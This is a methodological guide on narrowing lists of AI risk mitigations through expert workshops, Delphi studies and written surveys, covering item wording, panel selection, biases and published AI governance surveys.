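# Expert workshops and written surveys for narrowing lists of AI risk mitigations

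## Two ways of asking experts about AI risk mitigations

Governments, companies and researchers have proposed hundreds of measures for reducing the risks of artificial intelligence, from protecting employees who report dangers to controlling who may use a powerful model. No organisation has the money, staff or attention to carry out all of them. A common way to narrow the list is to ask experts which measures matter most, either by bringing them together in a workshop or by sending each of them a questionnaire.

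Measurements of how well mitigations work would be a better guide than expert opinion, but there are few of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science for policymakers, judged that evidence on how well AI risk management works in practice "remains limited". One reason is that there is too little incident reporting and monitoring to show whether a practice reduces harm, or even whether companies apply it consistently. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) similarly inventoried governance instruments at the corporate, national and international levels and found little evidence of how effective they are in practice.

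Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. Expert judgement is a stopgap until better evidence is available. It provides estimates of perceived effectiveness, meaning how well experts believe a measure would work, which can differ from how well it works in practice.

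An alternative to asking experts is to count how often published frameworks recommend each measure. Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) did this for 13 documents in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, but they warn that frequency does not necessarily reflect importance or adoption. A measure may appear often because it is easy to write down, or because one committee borrowed from another. The counts also depend on how the analysts define the categories, as an earlier version of the same work, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), points out.

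### The basic terms

Saeri and colleagues use **mitigation** to mean "an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk". One example is a third-party audit, in which an outside organisation examines a new AI model and the company's safety procedures before release, and reports what it finds. The audit reduces the likelihood of harm only if someone acts on the report. If the auditors find that the model gives useful help to someone planning a cyberattack, for example, the company can fix the problem or hold the model back.

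The qualifiers in that example matter because "audits" alone would be too broad to ask about. Bengio and colleagues use "audit" for any formal review of a model's performance and impacts, or of an organisation's compliance with standards and procedures, whether insiders or outsiders carry it out. An expert may think highly of outside audits but little of a company auditing itself. The word "action" also matters. Some documents recommend a good "safety culture", which probably does reduce risk, but Saeri and colleagues found that such broad conditions do not translate easily into actions an organisation can take.

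The **long list** is the full set of candidate mitigations at the start of an exercise. Saeri and colleagues' database, for example, holds 831. The **shortlist** is the smaller set that the organiser keeps after experts have judged the candidates. The test that a mitigation must pass to be kept varies considerably between exercises.

A **structured workshop** is a meeting with a facilitator and fixed stages. Participants typically propose ideas, merge those that overlap, then discuss and score the resulting list. Without this structure, as in a general conversation about AI policy, the organiser would have to guess what the participants thought. A **written survey** is a questionnaire that each expert answers once, without seeing anyone else's answers.

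Both methods often use a **Likert scale**, an ordered set of answers, typically five, that runs from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A survey item might read: "Before releasing a highly capable model, its developer should commission an independent third-party audit." The expert picks one answer, which the organiser usually codes as a number from 1 to 5. These numbers preserve the order of the answers, but the step from 2 to 3 may not be as large as the step from 4 to 5. An organiser who computes an average treats the steps as equal.

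### Agreement, disagreement and ranking

Asking experts to narrow a list of mitigations can mean at least three different tasks. An organiser who has not chosen between them may produce a shortlist that answers the wrong question.

An expert panel can help find the mitigations that nearly all its members support, find the ones that divide them and learn why, or rank mitigations so that someone with a limited budget knows where to start.

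Suppose ten experts rate how strongly they agree, on a five-point scale, that developers should adopt each of six mitigations, and the organiser has room for two. The figures below are made up.

| Mitigation | Ratings from ten experts | Average | Experts in favour (4 or 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Third-party audit before release | eight 5s, two 2s | 4.4 | 8 |
| Staged release, to a small group of users before the public | seven 5s, one 4, two 2s | 4.3 | 8 |
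| Reporting harmful incidents to an authority | one 5, nine 4s | 4.1 | 10 |
| Publishing a document on how the model was trained and tested | ten 4s | 4.0 | 10 |
| Pausing training when tests show a dangerous capability | five 5s, five 1s | 3.0 | 5 |
| Paying outsiders who find flaws in the model | ten 3s | 3.0 | 0 |

An organiser who looks for consensus by requiring every expert to be in favour keeps incident reporting and the published document. Ranking by average rating instead keeps the audit and staged release. The two shortlists share no items, although both come from the same sixty ratings by ten people.

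An organiser who wants to map disagreement would start with the pause in training, which appears on neither shortlist. It has the same average as paying outsiders to find flaws, and the two cases could hardly be less alike: the panel is at war over the pause and indifferent to the payments. (The indifference is a kind of consensus too, and a useful one if the aim is to strike items off the list. Agreement on a rating and agreement in favour of a measure are separate things.)

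Which list is right depends on how it will be used. If a group of companies has to sign a joint commitment, two firm opponents may be enough to block the audit, and the organiser will want to know about them at the start. But it would be odd for a foundation that can pay for two projects and needs nobody's signature to drop the two highest-rated measures because of two dissenters. Because people have few reasons to object to a measure that costs little and changes little, a strict consensus rule may also favour such measures over more useful ones.

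Ratings alone show where a panel disagrees but not why. The two experts who gave the audit a 2 might think that no outside organisation yet has the skill to examine such a model, or that a passed audit would reassure the public more than it should. The organiser needs to know which, because the first worry calls for training auditors and the second for limits on what a company may claim after passing.

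A ranking also depends on the criterion used. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda by the AI security company Irregular, the research organisation RAND and others, covers 18 areas of work, selected for importance and cost-effectiveness. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* gives a separate top ten for each criterion. That seems wiser than asking experts for one overall score, because they might interpret the question differently. One expert might give an expensive but powerful measure a 3 by averaging a 5 for importance and a 1 for cost-effectiveness, while another might score it on only one of the two.

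### Two choices inside "workshop or survey"

An organiser can decide separately whether experts exchange reasons and whether they rate mitigations privately. People often treat workshops and surveys as opposites, which makes these two decisions look like one.

Exchanging reasons lets experts learn what others on the panel know. Suppose one expert gives the audit a 2 because she believes that companies never grant outsiders enough access to test a model properly, while another panelist has just finished an audit with full access. In a one-round survey, neither learns what the other knows, and her rating stays at 2. If they exchange reasons, she may raise her rating, or she may explain why his case was exceptional and persuade him to lower his. An exchange can also reveal that experts are using the same term differently. Saeri and colleagues found that documents use "red teaming" (roughly,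 attacking a system to find its weaknesses) for work by different actors with different methods, so two experts can give it the same score with different activities in mind.

A drawback of discussion is that it can make experts' ratings less independent. Ten experts who have not spoken to each other give ten separate judgments, but if one fluent speaker convinces them all in a discussion, their ratings may hold little more information than that speaker's opinion.

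Private rating addresses a different problem, social pressure. An expert who doubts the value of audits may not want to say so in front of a possible future employer or a regulator who has spent years arguing for them. If the other experts can't see her score, she can listen to the whole case for audits and still give them a low score. The organiser may know who gave which answer, and often needs to, for instance to check whether people from industry rated differently from academics.

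Put together, the two choices give four forms that an organiser is likely to meet.

| Form | Do experts exchange reasons? | Do they rate privately? | What the organiser has at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-round survey | No | Yes | Separate ratings, with comments if the form has room for them |
| Delphi method | Yes, in writing and through the organiser | Yes | Ratings from every round, and written reasons |
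| Workshop with private scoring | Yes, aloud | Yes | Scores, and notes of the discussion |
| Meeting that agrees a text openly | Yes, aloud | No | A text that the participants accept |

(Open rating with no exchange of reasons is also possible: a show of hands before anyone has spoken. It exposes people to pressure and teaches them nothing, so few organisers would rest a shortlist on it.)

The **one-round survey** is the written survey defined earlier. *Expert Survey*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), is an example that addresses the related question of which research to fund. Its 53 experts each rated a subset of 105 research areas in AI reliability and security for importance and for tractability (how readily work on the area would bring progress).

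In the **Delphi method**, experts rate the items anonymously, see a summary of the panel's answers and reasons, and then rate again, usually for two or three rounds. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports an online Delphi study in which 24 experts based in the United States judged 11 categories of legal and policy measures over three rounds. Experts in a Delphi study explain their reasoning in written comments. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study with 272 experts on the risks themselves, collected comments alongside the numerical ratings in its second and third rounds and includes unattributed excerpts from them.

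Bengio and colleagues describe the Delphi method as a way to gather consensus. That is its most common use, but the method does not require consensus. In a *policy Delphi*, the organiser uses the same rounds to draw out opposing positions and the reasons behind them, without seeking agreement.

In a **workshop with private scoring**, experts discuss the items together, in person or by video call, and then each scores them privately. A well-known example is the nominal group technique, in which people write down ideas alone, share them in turn, discuss them and then vote privately. The discussion is faster and richer than exchanging written comments, but only the scores are private. Everyone knows who said what, so an expert who doesn't want the others to know her doubts has to leave them out of the discussion.

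In a **meeting that agrees a text openly**, the participants revise a draft until nobody objects strongly enough to block it. This leaves no individual ratings, so a reader cannot tell how many people supported a given measure or how strongly. In the United Nations report's disclaimer, for example, the panel's 40 members affirm their "broad" agreement with the findings, but no member has to endorse every point. If a similar text recommended third-party audits, the recommendation could have the support of all 40 members or only some of them.

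The word "consensus" in a title doesn't show whether a document came from a workshop or a written survey. *Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) sets out research priorities for AI safety in connection with an April 2025 conference, and its contributors spoke for themselves, not their employers. To learn how strongly experts back any single item in a document like this, a reader needs to find out whether anyone rated the items individually and whether they did so in front of the others.

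Separating the two choices also helps when a workshop and a survey produce different shortlists. The difference could come from the discussion, a different set of experts or a reworded item. If the workshop participants voted by raising their hands, it could also come from social pressure. An organiser who wants to isolate the effect of discussion can have the same people score the same items privately before and after it. Even then, a changed score shows only that something in the discussion influenced the expert, which might have been a good argument or the standing of the person who made it.

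## Preparing the list, the question and the panel

An organiser decides much of what a shortlist can contain before any expert answers a question. A measure missing from the long list can reach the shortlist only if somebody proposes it, and a vague measure may get there because nobody could tell what it involved.

### Compiling the long list

Saeri and colleagues' database of 831 mitigations is an obvious place to start. They built it using an "evidence scan", which is quicker than a systematic literature review. They picked 13 widely discussed documents from 2023 to 2025 and did not search for every relevant one. The documents include government guidance, research papers, a draft European code of practice and a Californian bill. The team sorted the mitigations into four categories with 23 subcategories.

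| Category | Mitigations | Largest subcategories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operational process | 295 (36%) | Testing and auditing (127), data governance (57), monitoring after release (50) |
| Governance and oversight | 248 (30%) | Risk management (125), board structure and oversight (35) |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 (21%) | Risk disclosure (44), system documentation (37) |
| Technical and security | 101 (12%) | Model safety engineering (38), security of models and infrastructure (32) |
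| Unclassified | 16 (2%) | |

A profile on generative AI from the US standards institute NIST (203 entries) and the British government's guidance on frontier AI (170) account for 45% of the entries, while the Californian bill supplied ten. The proportions in the table therefore depend a good deal on how finely two government bodies divided their advice. The scan also left out documents in other languages and measures for particular industries, and most of its sources address the companies that build the most capable models. A health ministry would find little in it about what hospitals should do when they buy AI.

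In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) started from AI incidents. They took 9,705 entries from three public collections and used a language model to extract how companies, courts and others reportedly responded. Four kinds of response did not fit the MIT categories: corrective and restrictive actions, legal enforcement, financial controls, and avoidance or denial. Together these made up 37% to 42% of the labels, depending on the collection.

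That overstates the gap in the list, because denying that anything went wrong is not a mitigation (Popchanovska and colleagues themselves argue that it can prolong the harm) and newspapers probably report lawsuits more readily than unpublicised repairs. But an organiser who compiles a list from published frameworks should at least check whether bans, fines and compensation belong on it.

Conservation scientists call the deliberate listing of options **solution scanning**. *Scanning the oceans for solutions* (2011), an early proposal for the method, found more than a hundred specific interventions for overfishing alone. Sutherland, Gardner and colleagues define it in *Solution scanning as a key policy tool* (2014) as listing all the known possibilities for addressing a problem before considering the evidence for any of them. Their own scan covered the ways ecosystems regulate things such as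 floods, pests and pollination. A specialist drafted the list for each one, all 14 authors revised and extended the drafts by email, and outside organisations and experts then commented. The final list had 296 interventions.

Listing the options is a separate step because people who go straight to the evidence tend to review only the options they already had in mind. Sutherland and colleagues point to a review of diversified farming whose search left out reduced livestock numbers and reduced use of agrochemicals, both of which were in their scan. Esmail, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Framing the Problem and Identifying Potential Solutions*, cite a study in which conservation practitioners had heard of only 57% of 28 possible interventions. A full list also lets readers see which options the organiser later dropped and ask why.

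A scan includes options regardless of their quality. The scan by Sutherland and colleagues includes options that its compilers thought unlikely to succeed, and two that contradict each other: thin the forest to protect it from bark beetles, and avoid thinning to protect it from root rot. It also reflects gaps in the knowledge of its compilers, who came mostly from western European institutions.

For AI, an organiser could ask one specialist per type of risk to draft a list, then circulate the drafts among people who build, buy, regulate or are affected by AI systems. Language models can help, but their output needs checking. When Saeri and colleagues tried AI assistants in 2025, the assistants missed some mitigations, merged others and invented a few, so the team went back through the documents by hand. Models have improved greatly since then, but it takes little effort to ask for an exact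 quotation for every item and search for it in the source.

### Merging duplicates and setting the level of detail

Nobody will rate 831 items carefully, and some of the 23 subcategories are too broad for experts to rate their names instead. The 125 entries under "risk management" range from assessing whether a company's safety framework is adequate to updating the checks an organisation makes before it buys generative AI. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked experts about 50 practices, and 25.5% answered "I don't know" for enterprise risk management, more than for any other practice.

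A better way to shorten the list is to rewrite each entry as a sentence that names who acts, what they do, to which systems and when. "External audit", "independent model evaluation" and "third-party assessment" may then become the same sentence, and the organiser can merge them. An inspection by a government agency should stay separate from an audit by a firm that the developer hires. To decide whether to merge two entries, the organiser can ask whether a well-informed expert could reasonably give them different scores. A record of which entries went into each item helps experts find a measure that has been merged.

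Duplicates left on the list distort the results in different ways, depending on the question. If experts rate every item separately, two versions of a popular measure can take two places on the shortlist. If experts may choose only ten items, supporters of that measure may split between the versions, and both may be left off the shortlist.

Items also need to be about equally specific, because vague ones win agreement more easily. For example, an expert who wants compulsory inspections and an expert who would accept only voluntary ones could both agree strongly with the made-up item "Advanced AI models should undergo appropriate auditing", although each would oppose what the other has in mind. The item includes no cost or deadline and obliges nobody to do anything, so there is little to object to. Rating scales make this worse, particularly for safety measures, nearly all of which sound desirable.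 Del Grande and Kaczorowski (2023), in *Rating versus ranking in a Delphi survey*, note that people who rate items tend to respond positively whatever the content, and that this is more likely when most of the items sound desirable.

Bundled items can attract agreement in a similar way. Consider "Developers should test models for dangerous capabilities and publish the results." An expert who cares about testing may agree and overlook her doubts about publication, while one who cares about openness may overlook doubts about testing. A bundle can also lose support if an expert marks down the whole item because she thinks publication would help attackers. In either case, the organiser can't tell which part the score reflects. Splitting any item whose parts could go ahead separately avoids this problem. Parts that are useless alone should stay together, such as an audit and the access to the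 model that it requires.

Splitting broad items into narrower ones can multiply the panel's work. For this reason, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the Delphi study of 272 experts, kept to 24 broad categories of risk. As a result, its category for weapons and cyberattacks covers both a state that builds autonomous weapons and a lone individual who misuses an off-the-shelf tool.

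### Wording the question

Organizers can ask experts how well a mitigation would work, how important it is, how feasible it is, or whether somebody should adopt it. Schuett and colleagues asked about adoption, by having experts say how much they agreed with statements about what AI companies "should" do. The answers measure support for adoption, which may differ from perceived effectiveness. An expert may support a measure with a small effect because it is cheap, or oppose an effective one because she thinks it is unfair.

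Esmail and colleagues separate an action's effects from its cost and acceptability. The public often prefers non-lethal control of problem animals, for example, even where it works less well and costs more. The word "importance" blurs such distinctions, since experts may take it to mean the size of the effect, its urgency or how neglected the measure has been. A question about feasibility should specify an actor and a date, because a measure that a large company could carry out next month may be years away for a regulator.

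The organiser also has to say which risk the measure is supposed to reduce, because the sources often don't. Of the 13 documents in the MIT scan, seven explicitly link mitigations to risks and four make no link at all. *Unmitigated?* (2026) similarly found that 71 of the 100 largest companies publicly reported some mitigation but rarely tied it to a specific risk.

If the question is about overall AI risk, each expert has to weigh the risks against one another. Someone who thinks engineered pandemics outweigh everything else will give a low score to labelling AI-generated video, however well she thinks the labels work. Asking about one risk at a time removes this hidden weighting, but 30 mitigations and five risks make 150 questions. An organiser can reduce that number by asking only about pairs with a plausible connection, provided someone looks out for measures with wide benefits. In the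 scan by Sutherland and colleagues, measures against soil loss, such as cover crops, helped with eight of the nine services.

How well mitigations are carried out also matters. Experts in the Delphi study of AI risks estimated harms twice, once under "business as usual" and once assuming that organisations and governments make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to address the risks. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years under business as usual, compared with five under pragmatic efforts. This helps estimate what mitigation in general might achieve, but the difference can't be attributed to audits or any other single measure because each expert had to imagine which efforts would be made.

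The format is still worth copying. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, published the wording, which specifies the scenario, the risk and the period from 2025 to 2030. Experts divide 100 points among five levels of harm. A question about a mitigation can be just as specific. Below are three versions of a question about the third-party audit.

| Wording | What it measures |
| --- | --- |
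| "Developers should commission an independent third-party audit before they release a highly capable model." (Strongly disagree to strongly agree) | Support for adoption, with beliefs about effect, cost and fairness mixed together |
| "Suppose that every such model had an audit by skilled outsiders with full access, and that developers fixed every serious problem found. How much would this reduce the likelihood of a major AI-assisted cyberattack in the next five years?" (Not at all to very greatly) | Perceived effectiveness against one risk, at its best |
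| "Suppose that a law required such audits from next year, with the auditors, access and enforcement that you actually expect. How much would this reduce the likelihood of a major AI-assisted cyberattack in the next five years?" (Not at all to very greatly) | Perceived effectiveness against the same risk, as people would probably carry it out |

An expert could coherently answer "strongly agree", "greatly" and "slightly" if she thinks audits could do a lot of good, expects weak ones, and wants them anyway as a start. If many experts' answers drop in the same way between the last two versions, the obvious next step is to work on access and enforcement. None of the three versions covers whether such a law is likely to pass, so an organiser who needs to know should ask that separately.

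A pilot with a few people who think aloud as they answer will catch many problems. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* piloted its severity scale with six experts and found that the $10 billion threshold for a financial catastrophe was too low, because some AI risks already cause more damage than that each year. The team raised the threshold to $100 billion, but this left a loss of $50 billion between two levels of the scale, so piloting the revised version is wise too. The scale also had no category for harm to AI systems, although one of the 24 risks concerned such harm. Several experts commented that their low ratings reflected confusion about the framing, and the team left this risk out of its main figures.

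*The COMET Handbook*, a guide for medical researchers who run such panels, advises against jargon. Anecdotal evidence it cites from pilot questionnaires suggests that even health professionals prefer lay terms. Experts on AI policy come from law, engineering, economics and other fields, so most of them will find some items outside their expertise, and a "don't know" option lets them say so.

### Choosing the panel

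No register lists every expert on AI risk, so organisers can't draw a random sample. They use **purposive sampling**, which means choosing people they judge to have the relevant knowledge. Schuett and colleagues first chose sectors (AI companies, academia, civil society and a mixed group that included government), then organisations within each sector, then people within each organisation, and finally added individuals from elsewhere. Starting from sectors makes it harder for organisers to fill the panel with people they already know. The team judged expertise by publications and job roles, but also considered who was likely to be available and willing to take part.

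The right mix of experts depends on the items on the list. A security engineer can judge whether a company could protect its model from theft, and a lawyer can judge whether a regulator would have the power to inspect it. Sector matters as well as field, since people at AI companies may answer differently from academics. People who wrote the documents behind the long list are natural candidates for the panel, but they would be rating their own proposals.

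The Delphi study of AI risks required its experts to have at least two years in a relevant role or three substantive contributions to research. They came from 37 countries, though 79% were from Europe or North America. They rated the severity of only the risks they knew about, so the figures for each risk come from between 34 and 163 people, far fewer than the 272 in the title. This keeps out uninformed guesses, but the study acknowledges that people may be especially worried about the risks they specialise in. Specialists in a mitigation may likewise overrate it.

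The trial protocol *Evaluation of interventions for informed consent for randomised controlled trials (ELICIT)* notes that Delphi studies have no standard calculation for panel size, but that panels of around 20 can give stable results. Its organisers wanted at least 20 people from each group left after three rounds and planned to invite 80, which allows for losing half of them twice. In a panel of 20, each vote changes the share in favour by five percentage points, so one vote can decide whether a measure close to the cut-off passes. An organiser who wants to compare companies with academics needs enough people in each group, not just in total.

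Refusals can bias a panel of any size. Schuett and colleagues got answers from 51 of the 92 people they invited. In the risk study, the team could track 826 invitations, which led to 163 completed surveys (20%). Others joined through a public form or professional networks, for which nobody can calculate a refusal rate. The team warns that experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risks may be more concerned about them than their colleagues are. In a survey on mitigations, people who think the whole list is misguided may not reply, which would make support look broader than it is. The organiser knows where everyone on the invitation list works, and can at least compare the workplaces of those who answered and those who didn't, then follow up with underrepresented groups.

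Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid because many of the best-informed people in the field work for AI companies or for organisations that campaign about AI. According to the same study, some panellists may hold positions with commercial or policy interests, but anonymous collection and aggregate reporting limit the influence of any individual's interests. That reasoning holds for one person with an unusual stake, but less well when many panellists share an interest, because together they shift the average. It seems better to ask each expert about employment, funding and any product or service that an item would favour, then check whether the shortlist changes when the responses of experts with a stake are left out. The owner of an auditing firm may know more about audits than anyone else on the panel, so excluding her from the start would waste that knowledge.

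Funders and organisers should make the same disclosure. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the risk study and reviewed its design, but had no influence on how the data were collected, analysed or reported.

### How much to ask of each expert

The survey by Schuett and colleagues had 50 statements, 20 of them optional, and took respondents a median of 11 minutes. Someone who answered every statement in that time spent about 13 seconds on each, including the time spent on definitions and personal details. That is enough time for experts to record an opinion they already hold, but not to form a new one. Experts in the risk study had to give many more answers, roughly 30 for each risk they chose to rate.

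Much of the evidence on burden comes from medicine, where researchers use Delphi panels to cut long lists of outcomes down to the few that every trial of a treatment should measure. Gargon, Crew and colleagues (2019), in *Higher number of items associated with significantly lower response rates*, compared 31 such studies. The response rate in the second round of voting was 1.4 percentage points lower for every ten extra items (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.5) and 0.8 points lower for every ten extra people on the panel. At that rate, a list of 100 items would have a response rate about ten points lower than a list of 30.

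List length is only loosely related to dropout. One study with 148 items kept 86% of its participants and another with nine items kept only 52%, and this comparison cannot prove that length caused people to drop out. Gargon and colleagues warn that people with minority opinions may be the ones who drop out. The remaining panel would then appear to agree more than the original one did.

The order of the items can also change the result. *Impact of question order on prioritisation of outcomes* (Brookes, Chalmers and colleagues, 2018) reports a randomised trial within a postal survey about surgery for oesophageal cancer. Patients and health professionals rated 68 outcomes. Half saw the quality-of-life questions first, and half saw the clinical questions first. The typical patient rated 66% of the quality-of-life items essential when they came first and about 90% when they followed the clinical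 items. Among professionals, 83% returned the questionnaire when the quality-of-life questions came first, compared with 52% when the clinical questions came first.

Brookes and colleagues then applied their rule for keeping items to each version separately. The rule kept 18 of the 68 items under only one of the two orders among patients, and 20 among professionals. These figures probably overstate the effect of order, since different and fairly small groups answered the two versions and would have disagreed somewhat anyway. Even so, they are evidence against an argument reported in *The COMET Handbook*, that order hardly matters in written surveys because people have time to think.

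The handbook repeats older advice to put general questions before specific ones and to group items by topic, whereas Brookes and colleagues suggest considering a random order. Del Grande and Kaczorowski combined the two approaches by sorting 41 items into themed lists, then shuffling both the lists and the items within them for each panellist.

When a list is still too long after merging, each expert can rate only part of it, as in the IAPS survey of research areas. If 60 experts each rate 30 items out of 120, each item gets 15 ratings on average. The organiser can assign items at random, which gives each item a similar mix of generous and harsh raters, or let experts choose the areas they know, which gives each item better-informed raters.

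## Running a written survey

Once the list, wording and panel are settled, a written survey takes a few weeks to run. Two surveys with the same lead author illustrate the steps, though their results were very different. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues asked 51 experts whether "AGI labs" should do each of 50 things. The term covered companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks) and others that do similar research. The experts approved of nearly everything. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues put 98 statements to 166 experts and found several questions that divided them.

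### From the pilot to the analysis

A pilot can catch missing items as well as badly worded ones. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, notes that researchers sometimes ask an open question first and use the most common replies as the answer choices in the main survey. The 2023 team asked for missing practices only at the end of the main survey, when it was too late for anyone to rate them. Respondents suggested 50 more, including protection for whistleblowers, caps on model size and disclosure of where training data comes from. A small pilot would probably have found some of these, but it would not have found them all, since only two of the 50 came from more than one person.

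The invitation should tell experts who is asking and why, how long the survey takes, when it closes and who will see the answers. The questionnaire should open with definitions. Schuett, Choi and colleagues defined seven terms but warn that experts may still have read them differently, partly because AI companies use some of them in other senses.

In both surveys, experts rated each item on a five-point Likert scale, coded from -2 to 2, with "I don't know" as a sixth option. The organiser should decide in advance how to count "I don't know" answers, because the choice can greatly change an item's result. In the 2023 survey, 40 of 51 experts (78%) agreed that labs should comply with information security standards. Seven of the others answered "I don't know", and excluding them raises agreement to 91%.

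A "not feasible" option is also useful. The least popular of the 50 practices was that labs should notify other labs before releasing a powerful model. Schuett and colleagues could not tell whether experts thought this was undesirable or just unlikely to happen, which anyone trying to make it happen would need to know.

Comment boxes help with the same problem. The 2023 survey did not ask for reasons, so the team could only speculate, for example, that support for registering large training runs with a "state actor" was lukewarm because nobody had said which one. In the thresholds survey, experts could explain their answers, and some questioned whether thresholds are a suitable tool at all, which none of the 98 statements covered. Analysing comments takes time. Three analysts read them separately, kept those that at least two of them found relevant to a theme, and then agreed on categories.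 An organiser with less time could show the box only to people who disagree or choose "not feasible".

Reminders are important. The 2023 team sent an invitation and a reminder, then wrote again in the last three days, partly because spam filters might have caught the earlier messages. The thresholds team extended its deadline three times.

Schuett and colleagues collected names and ratings in separate forms to keep responses anonymous, and 33 of the 51 respondents agreed to appear on a public list. The team also kept the demographic data and written answers private, since the field is so small that a job sector and a distinctive comment may be enough to identify someone. Because responses are anonymous, nobody can ask respondents to clarify their answers.

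The team publicly registered its analysis plan beforehand, which makes it harder to pick a flattering comparison afterwards. The survey gives the organiser a distribution of answers for each item, comparisons between groups of experts, and any reasons the experts wrote down.

### Fifty practices and very little opposition

On average, 85.2% of respondents to the 2023 survey agreed somewhat or strongly that labs should adopt a given practice. Only 4.5% of the 2,285 ratings were negative. Seven practices had the support of 50 of the 51 experts, including third-party audits, tests for dangerous capabilities and risk assessments before release. The most opposed practice was to avoid releasing a model much more capable than any existing one, with 16.2% disagreeing. Notifying other labs was the only practice without majority support (42.1%), mostly because so many experts were neutral or didn't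 know.

Similar averages can hide different distributions of responses. The statement that labs should not open-source powerful models (release them for anyone to download) unless they can show that this is safe enough averaged 1.25, and the statement that labs should avoid creating hype averaged 1.18. But 57% of respondents strongly agreed with the open-sourcing statement and 14% disagreed, compared with 33% and 2% for the statement about hype.

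Staff of AGI labs agreed more on average (1.54) than people from civil society (1.36) or academics (1.16). In *New Survey*, their summary of the results, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues wrote that "it appears that experts closest to the technology show the highest average agreement." The differences between lab staff and the other two groups were statistically significant, but the test treated every rating as if it came from a different person, so a few generous raters could account for much of the gap.

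On individual practices, no difference between sectors was statistically significant, which is unsurprising with about 25 lab staff and 13 people in each of the other groups. Still, lab staff in the sample were less supportive than academics of some of the measures that would constrain their employers most: notifying a government before release (0.5 against 1.5), registering large training runs with one (0.9 against 1.6), and pausing development when a model shows sufficiently dangerous capabilities (1.4 against 1.9). But they were more supportive of letting researchers from rival labs examine a model before release (1.2 against 0.3), so resistance to scrutiny alone doesn't explain their answers.

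### Why approval of everything cannot shorten a list

A company that wants to use these results to choose five practices could set a minimum share of experts who must agree, and raise it until the list is short enough.

| Minimum share of experts in agreement | Practices that pass, out of 50 |
| --- | --- |
| Two-thirds | 45 |
| 80% | 38 |
| 90% | 20 |
| 95% | 14 |

If the company raises the cut-off above 95%, it soon reaches the seven practices with 50 supporters each, which no cut-off can separate. It could break the tie by counting how many people agreed "strongly", but among the top five practices that number ranges only from 42 to 47. Differences this small are well within the margin of error and depend on how readily a few people use the word "strongly".

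The underlying problem is that the scale has a maximum score. An expert who wants both audits and a chief risk officer gives both that score, even if she thinks audits would prevent ten times as much harm. The survey doesn't record her view of their relative value, so no later calculation can recover it.

Vague wording pushes answers towards that ceiling, and Schuett and colleagues suspect that it raised agreement in their survey. Acquiescence bias, the habit of agreeing with statements whatever their content, has the same effect. *Much ado about acquiescence* (Lelkes and Weiss, 2015) mentions an often proposed remedy for this bias, which is to replace "agree" and "disagree" with answers that name the quality in question, such as "not at all effective" to "very effective". That may reduce the bias, but an expert can still rate every mitigation "very effective".

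The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, published two evaluations of the 2023 survey. Pacchiardi and Reinstein (2025) report in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* that both evaluators rated the paper highly. *Unjournal evaluation of Towards best practices in AGI safety* quotes the evaluators' main criticisms.

More than 40% of respondents worked at AGI labs, and according to the evaluation, the panel may have over-represented people who already favoured strict safety norms. A related criticism is that some statements came from what labs were already doing or planning, so lab staff were unlikely to object to them. The higher average agreement among lab staff fits this explanation, but the survey cannot confirm it.

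The criticism that matters most for shortlists is that the items captured "agreement in principle" without any trade-off. Would respondents still support red teaming or third-party audits, the evaluation asks, if these significantly delayed product releases? Nobody had to say. The evaluation also objects to the paper's conclusion that labs need to improve their risk management, since ratings of what labs *should* do contain no information about what they are doing. (The paper's case for that conclusion rests on a separate observation, that the team could find no public sign of structures such as board risk committees at the labs.)

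Schuett and colleagues call the high agreement in their survey "a feature, not a bug", because they wanted to find practices with broad support that others could then work out in detail. The survey did that well. A standards body considering an audit requirement, for example, can learn from it that almost nobody on the panel would oppose the idea. But the results give little help to a company that can afford only five practices and has to choose among them.

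### A survey that found division

Schuett, Choi and colleagues ran a survey on thresholds, which they define as points set in advance above which an AI system needs additional mitigations. They invited 379 people, including 268 members of a network of AI experts run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. Of the 166 who took part, 116 reached the end. All questions were optional, and the number of answers per statement fell from about 160 in the first group of statements to about 113 in the last. Organisers should therefore avoid putting the most important questions last for every participant.

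Some of the results closely resemble those from 2023. Experts agreed that thresholds should be verifiable by outsiders (an average of 1.56), future-proof (1.47) and enforceable (1.46), though few people would argue for unverifiable thresholds. The averages varied more when the statements offered competing answers to the same question, such as who should set the thresholds.

| Who should set thresholds | Average, from -2 to 2 |
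| --- | --- |
| Panels of stakeholders, including governments, companies and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | -0.03 |
| Governments alone | -0.42 |
| AI companies for now, governments eventually | -1.03 |
| AI companies alone | -1.43 |

An expert who agrees with "governments alone" can hardly also agree with "AI companies alone". By contrast, all 50 statements in the 2023 survey proposed that labs do something responsible, so an expert could support every one.

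Answers varied most on the statement that some thresholds should depend on training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act has such a threshold, at 10^25 operations. The average answer was 0.28, close to neutral. Experts who argued for the statement wrote that compute is easy to measure and that outsiders can verify it. Others objected that companies can game such a threshold and that it quickly goes out of date. A public consultation alongside the survey, with 45 participants, showed the same split. In it, 19 people valued compute as a proxy for what a model can do, and 25 called it an imperfect proxy for risk. These two views are compatible, which suggests that part of the disagreement is about what the threshold is for.

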